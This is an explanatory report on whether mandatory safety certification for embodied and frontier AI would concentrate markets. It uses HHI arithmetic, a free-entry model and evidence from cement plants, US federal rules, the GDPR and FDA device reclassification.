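# Does mandatory safety certification concentrate the markets for embodied and frontier AI?

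## Certification, market concentration and the argument that links them

Safety certification is a check that a product must pass before its maker may sell it. The certifier may be a government regulator or a government-approved private body. Airliners need certification almost everywhere. New cars need it in the European Union, but in the United States the manufacturer declares that a car meets the rules and is held responsible afterwards if it does not. This is called self-certification.

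Governments must now decide whether to require safety certification for two kinds of artificial intelligence. Embodied AI acts in the physical world through a machine such as a vehicle, robot or drone. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) recounts that the emeritus professor Gary Marcus urged Congress in 2023 to create a regulator for AI like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the US government has in effect begun to license frontier models.

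Many objections to mandatory safety certification concern competition. A check can cost about the same whether the maker sells ten units or ten million, so critics expect certification to favour incumbents (firms already in the market) over entrants (firms trying to join it). Defenders answer that this cost is small compared with an AI entrant's other costs.

### From liability to licensing

Certification sits near the strict end of a range of safety rules. Take a robot that carries shelves around a warehouse where people also work. Its maker's duties would depend on the kind of rule:

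| Form of rule | Before the first sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Nothing | The maker pays damages if a court holds it responsible for an injury |
| Disclosure | The maker publishes set information, such as test results and stopping distances | It updates the information and reports accidents |
| Self-certification | The maker tests the robot, keeps the records and signs a declaration that it meets the rules | Inspectors can demand the records, test robots and order a recall |
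| Audit | An outside auditor examines the maker's records and safety procedures, without a veto over the sale | The auditor returns at intervals |
| Certification of the product | A certifier examines the robot's design and must approve it | The maker keeps to the approved design; the certifier can withdraw approval |
| Licensing of the firm | A regulator must approve the company itself, including its staff and safety management | The regulator supervises the company and can suspend the licence, which halts all its products at once |

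The order is approximate, because ruinous damages can burden a firm more than a light certification requirement does. Governments also combine these rules, and a certified manufacturer may still be sued.

Liability gives a firm less reason to take care when the harm it might cause exceeds its assets, because the firm could not pay for all the damage. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof", and compulsory insurance is one remedy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that insurers should reliably reduce this problem among smaller frontier AI developers but could do little about it among the largest, whose assets are already enormous.

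Carnahan and Phelps (2018) explain in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, that regulators generally accept self-certification where a faulty product would do little harm, where penalties are adequate, or where there is a way to remove bad products from the market.

A single law can contain several of these forms. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, lets the makers of most machines certify themselves by signing a declaration that makes them responsible for the machine's compliance. According to a summary by the European Parliament, six higher-risk categories require an outside check, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Baker McKenzie's *Machinery Regulation* (2024) notes that the high-risk list also includes machinery with such systems built in. The warehouse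 robot could therefore fall under either rule. If a conventional sensor stops it when a person steps in front, the maker can probably self-certify, but if self-evolving software performs that safety function, the maker must go to a notified body, an organisation, usually private, that an EU state has designated to assess products for a fee.

The maker then has three routes. The notified body can examine the design, after which the maker builds copies under its own production controls. This resembles type certification of aircraft and type-approval of cars, where one approval covers every copy. The notified body can also approve the maker's whole quality system, in effect an audit the maker must pass, or verify machines one by one. Design approval is a fixed cost, whereas the cost of verifying each machine grows with sales, so individual verification may suit a firm that builds only a few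 machines a year.

For another group of machines, the regulation allows self-certification only if the maker follows published standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. A firm with an unusual design that no such standards cover cannot use this cheaper route, and entrants may well be the firms with unusual designs. Even after approval, authorities can order the recall of a machine that meets every requirement if it turns out to be dangerous.

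Writers on AI use the word "licensing" loosely, for approval of a model as well as approval of a company. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), for example, lists type certification of aircraft, which is a check on a product, among its templates for AI licensing. The difference matters to a newcomer, because it would need a company licence before it could sell anything. It also matters to the regulator. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the model a poor target for rules, because the capabilities and risks of an AI system increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power that runs it.

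### What concentration measures, and what it misses

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI: take each firm's percentage share, square it, and add up the squares. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent:

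30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

The index runs from near 0, for a market of many small firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. US competition authorities generally call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In such a market, they presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to increase market power.

Because the HHI squares market shares, small firms barely affect it. Suppose that the four firms hold 99 percent of sales, in the same proportions as before, and that twenty workshops hold 0.05 percent each. The HHI is 2,548, of which all twenty workshops together contribute a twentieth of one point. A new certification rule then drives out every workshop, and the four large firms gain their customers in proportion to size. The number of sellers falls from 24 to 4, but the HHI rises by only 52 points, to 2,600. By contrast, a merger of the two 20-percent firms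 would remove only one seller but raise the index by 800. A critic of the rule who counts closures and a defender who cites the nearly unchanged HHI can therefore both be right.

The index also does not show which firms hold the shares. If four newcomers replaced the four large firms and took exactly their shares, the HHI would not change. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2022) therefore advises reading concentration alongside rates of entry and exit. It adds that the industry categories in official statistics seldom match real markets. This is a particular problem for certified products, because a category as broad as medical instruments includes both heart valves and dental chairs, which few buyers would treat as substitutes.

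These measures can diverge, as they have in Britain. According to the CMA's *The State of UK Competition Report 2024* (2024), average concentration was about the same in 2022 as in 1997. Over roughly the same period, fewer firms entered and left most sectors, and the largest firms became more likely to stay the largest. Markups, the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit, rose by about 10 percent. The four industries with the highest markups were neither especially concentrated nor becoming so. A safety rule that mainly kept entrants out could produce a similar pattern, which the HHI alone would not reveal.

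Prices and firm sizes are also hard to interpret. A price rise after a certification rule comes in may reflect weaker competition, or it may only pass on the cost of testing. A higher markup is ambiguous too, because a firm with larger fixed costs has to charge more above the cost of each unit to break even. The share of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, which in EU usage have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets) can fall because firms merge or grow, as well as because they close. The Economics Observatory's *How is competition changing across the UK economy?* points out that average markups can rise when efficient firms displace inefficient ones, making competition look weaker when it is in fact stronger. Certification could have a similar effect by removing the makers of unsafe products.

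### The entrenchment argument

Critics from different parts of the political spectrum argue that licensing would protect large AI firms. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) called it "impractical and anti-competitive", and proposed standards and a dedicated regulator instead. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) expects official vetting of models to lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the firms it regulates. The full argument needs four premises.

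1. *Certification imposes costs that do not shrink with sales.* R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* gives the arithmetic: a $2 million compliance bill is 0.2 percent of revenue for a billion-dollar company and 20 percent for a start-up with revenue of $10 million. Against this, lawmakers can tie the burden to size through lower fees, exemptions or checks on single units.
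2. *These costs deter entrants and remove small firms.* An entrant has to pay before it has sold anything, and a small incumbent may find that its sales no longer cover the bill. On the other hand, a certificate can help an unknown firm by giving buyers a reason to trust a product with no track record.
3. *In AI, these costs would be large beside the other barriers to entry.* Carpenter and Ezell supply the main reason for doubt: computing power for a frontier model is so expensive that it may limit the field to a few firms whatever the law requires.
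4. *Fewer firms compete less on safety and are harder to oversee.* Safety competition is rivalry in which firms win customers by being safer, or lose them by being less safe, and it needs customers who can go elsewhere. But rivalry can also push firms to release products too early, and a regulator can watch five companies more closely than fifty.

If the first two premises are true, a conclusion about certified markets in general follows. The third premise applies that conclusion to AI, but it need not hold equally for all AI, because a robotics start-up can spend far less on its product than a frontier developer spends on training, so the same certificate would take up more of its budget. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists economies of scale, data advantages and network effects among the forces that shape AI markets, and also predicts that AI will help new firms challenge established ones.

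Premise 4 turns a complaint about markets into an argument about safety. A government could accept that certification concentrates the industry and still judge the added safety worth it, but if premise 4 is true, certification might undermine the safety it is meant to provide. Not all the evidence favours the critics. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), which warns at length about concentration in AI, also blames intense competition for the rush to bring models to market.

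### Separating certification from scale

The first two premises are hard to test, as R Street's own evidence shows. R Street reports that the number of US community banks fell 30 percent, from 6,802 in 2012 to 4,750 in 2019, after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened financial regulation. But the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s. To isolate the Act's effect, one would have to subtract the banks that would have closed or merged anyway, and nobody can observe that number directly. A long-term trend is a less likely explanation in R Street's other main example, the EU's data protection law, because R Street reports that concentration among suppliers of web technology rose by 17 percent within a week. But that law governs how firms handle data and does not require approval of a product before sale.

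In certified industries, it is hard to tell whether certification causes concentration. An airliner takes billions of dollars to design and can kill hundreds of people if it fails. The expense would keep the number of makers small under any law, and the danger leads governments to require certification. Few firms and strict certification would therefore appear together even if neither caused the other. Concentration may also lead to certification. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval works partly because an industry has few enough firms for a regulator to watch, though they stress that nobody has proved this. If so, governments may adopt certification more readily in industries that are already concentrated.

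For these reasons, a concentrated, certified industry is not enough to show that certification caused the concentration. Fixed costs can concentrate an industry without certification, and the CMA tentatively attributes most of the rise in British markups to spending on things like research, software and branding. *Beyond Monoliths* described growing concentration in frontier AI in 2025, when no US law required certification of a model, and traced it to the expectation that the makers of the best models would capture most of the market. Conversely, US law requires independent testing of children's products, and small manufacturers still make them, although the Consumer Product Safety Commission staff's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations* found that the cost remains significant for some.

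Better evidence comes from a rule that changes for one group of products but not for a similar group. Suppose that 20 firms a year enter each of two lines of machinery. Certification becomes compulsory in one line, and entry there drops to 12. Over the same period, entry in the other line drops to 17, perhaps because borrowing became more expensive. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the loss of eight entrants a year to the rule, but subtracting the other line's drop of three reduces the estimate to five. This estimate is right only if entry in both lines would have changed by the same amount without the rule. It overstates the loss if some firms switched to the line without certification.

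The EU's machinery rules may eventually allow such a comparison between machines that need a notified body and machines that do not. Researchers would need several years of data, because machines on the market before the 2027 deadline can stay there and old certificates remain valid until their expiry dates. Makers therefore have a reason to release products before the deadline, which would exaggerate the fall in new products afterwards.

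The CPSC lets registered small-batch manufacturers prove compliance with some requirements without third-party tests, so a researcher could also compare firms just below the size limit with firms just above it. Some firms may hold their sales down to stay exempt, which would spoil the comparison but also suggest that the cost of testing matters to them.

A more direct approach is to work out how much certification adds to the cost of bringing a product to market. The certifier's fee is a poor guide because, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, the main expense of approval is the experiments that come before the decision. A careful firm would have run some of those experiments anyway, so only the extra testing, paperwork and delay count as costs of certification. Surveys of manufacturers can measure part of this cost, but they miss entrepreneurs who never started a company because of it.

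## How certification costs change the number of firms

In the standard economic account of entry, firms keep joining a market until the next one would lose money. A higher cost of entry therefore leaves room for fewer firms. How many fewer depends mostly on the size of the certification cost relative to everything else a firm must pay for before it can sell.

### A model of free entry

Suppose that n identical firms make the same warehouse robot. The price P falls in a straight line as their total output Q rises:

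P = a − bQ

Here a is the price at which nobody buys, each extra robot lowers the price by b, and each robot costs c to build. As in the Cournot model, every firm chooses its output, q, taking its rivals' output as given.

A firm that builds one more robot gains the margin P − c, but it also lowers the price of the q robots it was already selling, which costs it bq. It stops expanding when the gain and the loss are equal, at P − c = bq. Because the firms are identical, total output is nq. Putting that into the price equation gives each firm's output and margin:

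q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))

P − c = (a − c) / (n + 1)

Margin times output is what a firm earns before fixed costs:

S / (n + 1)², where S = (a − c)² / b

S measures the size of the market. It grows with the number of buyers and with the amount they will pay above the cost of building a robot. A monopolist would earn S/4.

Each firm must also pay a fixed cost, F, for design, tooling and testing. Firms enter as long as their earnings cover F, so entry stops at

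n + 1 = √(S/F)

with n rounded down, since a fraction of a firm cannot enter.

Suppose S is €1,000 million over the life of one generation of robots and F is €10 million. The square root of S/F is 10, so the market holds nine firms and the HHI is 1,111. If a certification rule adds €5 million to each firm's fixed cost, the square root falls to about 8.2, which leaves seven firms and an HHI of 1,429. The margin on each robot rises by a quarter, but total output falls by less than 3 percent. Leaving aside any gain in safety, buyers are about €22 million worse off. The seven remaining firms, which just broke even before the rule, together earn a profit of about €4 million.

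If the fixed cost F is €90 million before certification, the market holds only two firms, and a €5 million certificate doesn't change that number. A third firm would earn €62.5 million, which is too little to cover F even without the certificate.

| Fixed cost per firm, before and after a €5 million certificate | Firms | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million → €15 million | 9 → 7 | 1,111 → 1,429 |
| €60 million → €65 million | 3 → 2 | 3,333 → 5,000 |
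| €90 million → €95 million | 2 → 2 | 5,000 → 5,000 |

The effect of certification on the number of firms depends on the ratio of its cost, C, to the fixed cost, F, that firms pay anyway. Before rounding, the rule divides n + 1 by √(1 + C/F). A certificate that costs half of F lowers n + 1 by 18 percent, and one that costs an eighteenth of F lowers it by less than 3 percent. Small ratios do little harm on average, but rounding can make them matter in some markets, as the middle row of the table shows. Where only three firms fit and the third barely breaks even, a small extra cost can remove it and turn the market into a duopoly.

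Charging per unit instead of per design only partly avoids the problem. An inspection fee on every robot raises c, which reduces S. If the fee narrows the gap between a and c by 5 percent, S falls by almost 10 percent and the market supports eight firms instead of nine.

*Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) shows that free entry in markets like this one tends to produce too many firms, because an entrant counts the sales it takes from rivals as a gain, while society bears the cost of another set of designs and factories. In the example with F at €10 million, the combined gains of buyers and firms would be highest with four firms rather than nine. A fall in the number of firms is therefore not necessarily a loss overall, though buyers pay more.

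Sutton (1991), in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, dropped the assumption that F is given. In some industries firms win customers by outspending each other on research or advertising, so F grows with the market, and even a very large market may have room for only a few firms. As F grows, a certificate with a fixed price becomes a smaller share of the cost of entry.

### Costs that the certifier's price list leaves out

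The €5 million in the example represented the full cost of certification. Several costs other than the certifier's fee burden entrants more than incumbents.

Delay is one cost of certification. A firm that spends €10 million on a design and then waits a year for approval has that money tied up for the year. This costs €0.8 million for an established company that can borrow at 8 percent, and €3 million for a start-up whose investors expect a 30 percent return. The start-up must also pay its engineers while it has no sales, whereas the established company can pay them from the revenue of its older products. Delay also costs more where products age quickly. If a robot sells for five years before a better one replaces it, and a rival's robot is already on the market, a year's wait can cost up to a fifth of the sales.

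Uncertainty about approval can deter more entrants than the certification fee does. Suppose design and certification together cost €15 million, as before, but half of all applications fail and a failed firm recovers nothing. An entrant will now try only if success would bring in at least €30 million. The market then supports only four firms, compared with seven when approval is certain. This is an extreme case, because certifiers usually let a firm correct its product and apply again, but it shows why a predictable certifier can be worth more to entrants than a cheap one. A refusal that an incumbent with ten products could absorb may also put a start-up with a single product out of business.

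Learning how to deal with a certifier works like another fixed cost that a firm spreads over many applications. A company on its tenth submission knows which tests the certifier accepts and how to present the results. A newcomer has to learn this or hire someone who knows it. Incumbents do not always have the advantage, because the first firm to bring a new kind of product to a certifier may have to help work out how to test it, and later applicants can copy the method.

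Exempting products already on sale, known as grandfathering, can delay certification's effect on the number of firms. In the earlier example with nine firms, a rule that requires the €5 million certificate only for new robots has no immediate effect. But if firms later leave for unrelated reasons, no newcomer replaces them until fewer than seven remain, because an eighth firm would earn €12.3 million and pay €15 million. With seven firms left, each incumbent earns €15.6 million on a product that cost it €10 million. The incumbents gain from the rule without paying for certification, and a count of closures in the first year or two would not detect the effect.

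### Theories in which certification helps competition

So far S has stayed fixed while F rose, but certification can also raise S if buyers will pay more for a certified product. In the example, nine firms would remain after a 50 percent rise in F if S also rose by 50 percent. S would rise that much if the gap between a and c widened by about 22 percent.

Leland (1979) gave the classic reason to expect certification to increase the number of firms in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*. Suppose that half of all robots are safe and worth €100,000 to a buyer, the other half are unsafe and worth €40,000, and buyers cannot tell them apart. Buyers will then pay no more than the average, €70,000. If a safe robot costs €80,000 to make, its makers leave the market, and once buyers realise this, they pay only €40,000. If a certificate costing €10,000 per robot shows buyers which robots are safe, a safe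 robot costs €90,000 and sells for €100,000, so firms that could not have survived without certification can enter the market.

The benefit should be greatest for unknown firms. Daniel Carpenter, co-author of *An FDA for AI?*, made a broader version of this argument with Grimmer and Lomazoff in *Approval Regulation and Endogenous Consumer Confidence* (2010). If a regulator keeps bad products out, people become more willing to try any product of that kind, and total sales can be higher than without the barrier.

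These arguments hold only if buyers cannot judge safety for themselves, the certifier can judge it better than they can, and buyers care about the danger in question. A warehouse owner will pay for a robot that does not injure the staff, but someone who buys a drone may pay nothing extra to protect strangers on the ground. Even when these conditions are met, the arguments only support making certificates available, since safe firms would often buy them voluntarily. Requiring certification needs a further justification, such as harm to bystanders, buyers who do not understand the certificates, or the risk that one firm's accident frightens customers away from every other firm. Leland himself warned that a profession allowed to set its own standard might set it too high. The FDA's relaxation of approval rules for some medical devices offers a direct test of which effect is larger.

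Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, found that a minimum standard can benefit buyers even when they can observe quality. In his model, two firms first choose a quality and then compete on price. Without a standard, one firm makes a luxury product and the other a basic one, because they would compete harder on price if their products were similar. A minimum standard forces the basic firm to improve its product. The luxury firm also improves its product to keep it distinct, but by less, because further quality is increasingly expensive. The two products end up closer in quality, so the firms compete harder on price and buyers get more quality for their money.

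This result depends on its assumptions more than Leland's does. The standard must be mild enough for the basic firm to survive, so the theory describes prices among a given number of firms and does not explain how many firms there will be. The cost of quality must also be a fixed cost, and firms must compete by setting prices. *Minimum Quality Standards Under Cournot Competition* (Valletti 2000) instead has firms choose output, as in the free-entry model above, and finds that a mild standard then lowers total welfare. Theory alone cannot settle whether certification helps or harms competition, so the effect has to be measured.

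### Cement plants after the Clean Air Act Amendments

The 1990 Amendments to the US Clean Air Act came close to requiring a certificate only from newcomers. All cement plants had to obtain operating permits, but new plants also had to go through an environmental certification. Industry sources told Ryan (2012), who studied the law's effects in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, that this certification would add $5 million to $10 million to the cost of a new plant. Regulators took 12 years to issue final limits for the newly regulated pollutants, so in the meantime the law changed the cost of entry without directly changing the cost of making cement.

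Cement also resembles the product in the free-entry model. One firm's cement is much like another's, and it costs so much to transport that the United States is divided into 27 regional markets. The median market has four firms.

Nobody can look up the full cost of entering such a market, so Ryan inferred it from what firms did. He used data from 1980 to 1999 on when plants opened, closed and expanded, and estimated the profit a new plant could expect in each market. If firms stay out despite a large expected profit, entry must be expensive. He repeated the calculation for the years before and after 1990 to find how the cost of entry had changed.

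He counted 15 entries before 1990 and 4 afterwards. He estimated that the average entry cost rose by about $44 million, from about $183 million. The standard error is $21 million, so the data are compatible with a rise of anything from almost nothing to more than $80 million. The other costs in the model, such as the cost of expanding a plant, showed no significant change, apart from some evidence that cutting capacity had become more expensive.

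Ryan then simulated a typical market under the old and the new entry costs, starting with two incumbents and two potential entrants. The market had four active firms in 132 of 200 periods under the old costs and in 78 under the new ones. The average number of firms fell from about 3.6 to 3.3, and the price of cement rose from about $67 to $68 a ton. Buyers lost roughly $63 million in present value, while the larger incumbent's profit rose by $33 million, or 6 percent. That incumbent would have been better off under the new law as long as its own operating permit cost less than $33 million. The Environmental Protection Agency expected permits to cost at most $5 million.

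When Ryan started the simulation with an empty market, producers did not gain, because every firm had to pay the higher entry cost and competition to enter eliminated the benefit of having fewer rivals. The incumbents' gain comes from having entered before the rule, as the grandfathering example would suggest.

He estimated the loss for the whole country at $810 million or more, again with a wide margin of error. He did not count the benefits of cleaner air, so the estimate can't show whether the law was worthwhile overall. The simulation also holds demand constant, whereas a growing market would attract more entrants.

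The $44 million figure is hard to explain. If certification added at most $10 million to an average entry cost of $183 million, the free-entry formula implies that n + 1 would fall by less than 3 percent, which would usually be too small to notice. One explanation is that the engineering estimate omitted delay, legal risk and local opposition, all of which a formal review can bring. Another is that something else discouraged entry after 1990. The Amendments applied to every market at once, so Ryan had no unregulated market for comparison. Exits also fell from 51 to 6, which is equally consistent with incumbents being protected and with the industry having finished closing its old plants in the 1980s.

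Ryan's estimate also rests on only nineteen entries and on the assumption that entry costs follow a bell curve. The firms that enter are mostly those with unusually low costs, so the estimated average cost depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve for firms that never entered. The direction of his result therefore deserves more confidence than its size.

### American regulation since 1970

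The cement evidence covers only one rule in one industry. Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, tried to answer the same question for most of the American economy. He collected 3,035 major federal rules covering areas such as pollution, workplace safety and food safety, and estimated what each cost the firms it applied to. He then compared small and large establishments in the same industry, state and year, before and after those costs rose.

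When regulatory costs doubled, employment at large establishments grew by 1.4 percent and employment at small ones shrank by 1.5 percent. These opposite changes may explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether regulation reduces employment. Singla also found that small firms did worse in industries that rely heavily on outside finance, which supports the idea that the cost of capital makes regulation harder on small firms.

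He concludes that regulation explains 31 percent of the rise in the HHI and 37 percent of the rise in markups among the largest tenth of firms. He calculated these figures by multiplying the estimated effect of regulatory costs by the rise in those costs, then dividing by the actual rise in the HHI or in markups. The method assumes that an effect measured from differences between firms and industries also holds for the whole economy over several decades.

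Singla's data are also a reason for caution. He had exact costs for only 400 rules and trained a machine-learning model on them to extract costs from the text of the others. The official figures are themselves regulators' forecasts. He divided each rule's cost equally among the establishments it covered, so his finding that small firms pay more per employee follows partly from that assumption. His HHI covers only publicly listed companies, so it leaves out most small firms and many large private ones.

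His best check used rules that agencies proposed but never adopted. If technology or imports were driving both regulation and concentration, concentration should also have risen alongside the abandoned rules, but it did not. This makes it more likely that regulation had some effect, but it does not confirm the 31 to 37 percent figure.

Until the late 1990s, small firms faced lower regulatory costs per employee than large ones, and concentration rose with regulation alongside signs of healthy competition, such as higher productivity. Later the burden shifted towards small firms, and the pattern reversed. The effect of regulation on market structure therefore seems to depend on which firms bear the cost as well as on its size.

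Singla also examined large companies' comments on proposed rules between 2003 and 2018. They opposed rules that exempted small firms 64.5 percent of the time and supported rules that also covered small firms 81 percent of the time. He interprets this as evidence that large companies will accept a cost if it hurts their smaller rivals more, which is what critics of AI licensing suspect. But the two groups of rules may differ in other ways, and a company can oppose an exemption for its rivals simply because it thinks the exemption is unfair. Singla reduced the first problem by comparing companies' views of the same rule, and still found that support rose with company size.

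Few of the rules in his data required approval before sale. Most made firms buy equipment, change materials or file paperwork. So his results are evidence about fixed compliance costs in general, and certification is only one source of those costs.

### Web technology after the GDPR

The third test is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) is the source of R Street's figure of a 17 percent rise in concentration within a week. The researchers scanned more than 27,000 websites 14 times between May and December 2018, recording which outside companies, or vendors, each site used for services such as advertising and counting visitors.

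In the week after the law took effect, websites cut the number of vendors they used by about 15 percent. They were more likely to keep the large ones, and the HHI of the vendor market rose from 146 to 171. That 17 percent increase is large because the index started so low, and the market remained far below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. However, treating all web services as one market makes it look more competitive than its parts. The HHI rose from 348 to 436 in advertising and from 4,116 to 4,355 in audience measurement.

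Without Google's and Facebook's services, the index would have fallen slightly instead of rising. Of the sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival and then dropped one, 98.9 percent kept Google.

This happened within days, too fast for compliance costs to have bankrupted the small vendors, so the free-entry model does not describe it well. Websites chose their vendors, and Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, explain why they might have preferred large ones. Under the GDPR, a website can share liability for a vendor's violations. A site that cannot check how a vendor handles data may assume that a large company has the lawyers and systems to comply. Large companies can also obtain users' consent for many services at once.

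Websites treated a vendor's size as a substitute for proof of compliance. The comparison with product certification is therefore less damaging than R Street implies. A small vendor with a trusted certificate could have offered the assurance that customers sought in Google's size, which is Leland's argument. But websites might not have trusted the certificate, and the cost of obtaining it might have driven some vendors out of the market anyway.

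Peukert and colleagues followed 110,000 websites from a year before the law to six months after it to account for existing trends. They found smaller and more mixed changes. Google's share rose by 0.4 percentage points in advertising, from about 27 percent, and by 1.4 points in analytics, from about 39 percent. It fell by 1.1 points in video and audio players and by 0.4 points in services that deliver website content and code. The gains came in markets that depend on personal data, where one would expect a data protection law to matter most.

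The rise in concentration mostly did not last. Johnson and colleagues found that the overall HHI was back at 146 by the end of 2018, though advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before the law. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) covers a longer period, comparing the companies that tracked users through mobile apps in 2017 and 2020. Its version of the HHI changed little, going from 1,120 to 1,150, or from 710 to 670 when more popular apps counted for more.

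These comparisons are weaker than they look, because Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the law and no control group. Vendor use had been growing for years, so some of the apparent recovery may be growth that would have happened anyway. *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2026) did use a control group, and found that the law removed about four trackers per publisher, or 15 percent. It measured tracker use, not the concentration of the companies behind the trackers. Even a control group is imperfect here, since Peukert and colleagues found that websites outside the law's reach also cut back.

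Weak enforcement may be another reason concentration fell back after the GDPR. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites that had dropped vendors in May 2018 had time to notice that others had kept theirs without being fined. A certification rule is harder to ignore, because the product cannot go on sale until it is certified. If weak enforcement explains the fall in concentration after the GDPR, a certification rule might not be followed by a similar fall.

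## American medical devices when approval rules were relaxed

The evidence from cement plants and web vendors is only indirect. Medical devices allow a closer test of certification, because the FDA has sometimes relaxed its rules for one type of device and left similar types under the old ones.

### Three classes of device

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a tongue depressor (Class I) generally only has to register its factory and follow basic rules on labelling and manufacturing. The maker of a blood pressure monitor (Class II) usually needs "510(k)" clearance, which requires showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The maker of a pacemaker (Class III) needs premarket approval, which generally requires clinical trials. A device unlike anything on the market starts in Class III unless its maker persuades the FDA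 to put it in a lower class.

| Class | Usual requirement before sale | Share of device types | Average cost of reaching the market | FDA-related part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Registration of the factory | 41% | No estimate | No estimate |
| II | 510(k) clearance | 56% | $31 million | $24 million |
| III | Premarket approval | 2% | $94 million | $75 million |

The cost figures come from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010), which surveyed 204 mostly young companies. According to MedCity News, the survey's sponsors included the associations of device manufacturers and venture capitalists, both of which wanted faster approval. Its lead author, Makower (2025), told the Senate that he had founded 11 device companies. The FDA also had concerns about the survey, and its testimony to the Senate health committee (HELP) refers to a July 2011 document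 about them.

A bigger problem is that the survey counts everything "FDA-dependent or related" as a cost, not only the extra work that certification causes. Other definitions of cost give very different totals. Sertkaya, Jessup and DeVries (2019) put the cost of developing a complex device at $526 million, because they included failed projects and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere.

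Taken at face value, the survey implies that moving a device from Class III to Class II would cut the cost of reaching the market by two-thirds. In the free-entry model, n + 1 would then rise by about 74 percent. The true saving is probably smaller, because a Class III device such as a pacemaker costs more to develop than a Class II device such as a blood pressure monitor under any rules.

### What happened when the FDA lowered a device's class

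Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied two kinds of FDA reclassification. In the first, the FDA moved 12 device types from Class III to Class II, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion implants. Their makers still needed certification, but a cheaper kind. In the second, the FDA moved about 120 types, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998, and their makers no longer needed clearance.

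Rogers left out the Class III devices that companies had petitioned the FDA to reclassify. A company may petition when it already has a new product planned, and patent filings for those devices did jump in the year of the announcement.

Rogers compared each reclassified device type with types whose rules had stayed the same, as in the earlier example of two lines of machinery. He did this separately for each reclassification and then combined the results, a design called stacked difference-in-differences. Keeping the cases separate avoids the common error of using types reclassified earlier as the comparison for those reclassified later. A type reclassified in 1994 may still be attracting firms in 2002, which would hide part of the effect of a 2002 reclassification.

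The estimates depend on the comparison devices, so Rogers tried three sets:

- Matched devices had similar numbers of patents and new firms in the five years before the change. Rogers prefers this set.
- "Intuitive" comparisons treat similar ailments and carry similar risks. For example, he compared daily-wear soft contact lenses, which the FDA reclassified, with extended-wear lenses, which stayed in Class III.
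- Later-treated devices are ones that the FDA reclassified only after the study period, so they may have been borderline cases all along.

In the decade before each change, the reclassified and comparison devices followed similar trends. Companies also had trouble predicting the changes. The FDA took about ten years to announce the contact lens decision, partly because the key evidence was in manufacturers' confidential applications.

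These are the results with the matched devices, as averages per device type per year:

| Change | Outcome | Before | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to II | New firms submitting a device to the FDA | 0.07 | 0.42 (600%) |
| Class III to II | Firms with other FDA-reviewed devices entering this type | 0.28 | 1.38 (about 490%) |
| Class III to II | New devices submitted | 0.95 | 3.00 (about 320%) |
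| Class II to I | New firms filing patents | 7.45 | 5.38 (72%) |

The 600 percent rise means a typical device type gained a new firm every two years instead of every fourteen. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* also gives absolute figures, for an earlier version of the results. The number of new devices rose by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5, and roughly 30 percent of them came from new entrants.

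Companies that already sold other devices accounted for about three-quarters of the additional entry. The share of new firms among all entrants barely changed, from 20 percent to 23 percent. Premarket approval had kept out new firms and existing device makers in similar proportions. This supports the critics' claim that certification deters entry, but gives less support to the claim that it mainly deters newcomers.

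Rogers also found evidence that supports the critics. Among firms that had dealt with the FDA before, submissions from the least experienced quarter rose by about 850 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the most experienced quarter. The least experienced firms started from a lower base, which inflates their percentage, but the gap is large. The new firms were also mostly independent. Of 20 new spinal implant makers that Rogers checked, only one was a subsidiary.

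The estimate for moves from Class II to Class I is weaker. Class I makers don't submit their devices to the FDA, so Rogers had to count firms that filed patents, and many patents never become products. The 72 percent figure also depends on the statistical method. When he used logarithms, which give less weight to device types with very large numbers of patents, the increase was about 10 percent. With a third method, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rise in entry after moves from Class III to Class II persisted under all three methods.

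Rogers reports that prices fell by 32 percent after device types moved to Class I, and did not change noticeably after they moved to Class II. The 32 percent is a difference in logarithms, which equals a fall of about 27 percent. The prices are what insurers paid for outpatient procedures that used the devices, because Rogers had no prices for the devices themselves. He used a language model to match devices to procedures. When he used matches made by human coders instead, the fall was about 13 percent. Ten of the 15 device types in the main price estimate are for blood tests, so an unrelated change in payments for blood tests could look like an effect of reclassification.

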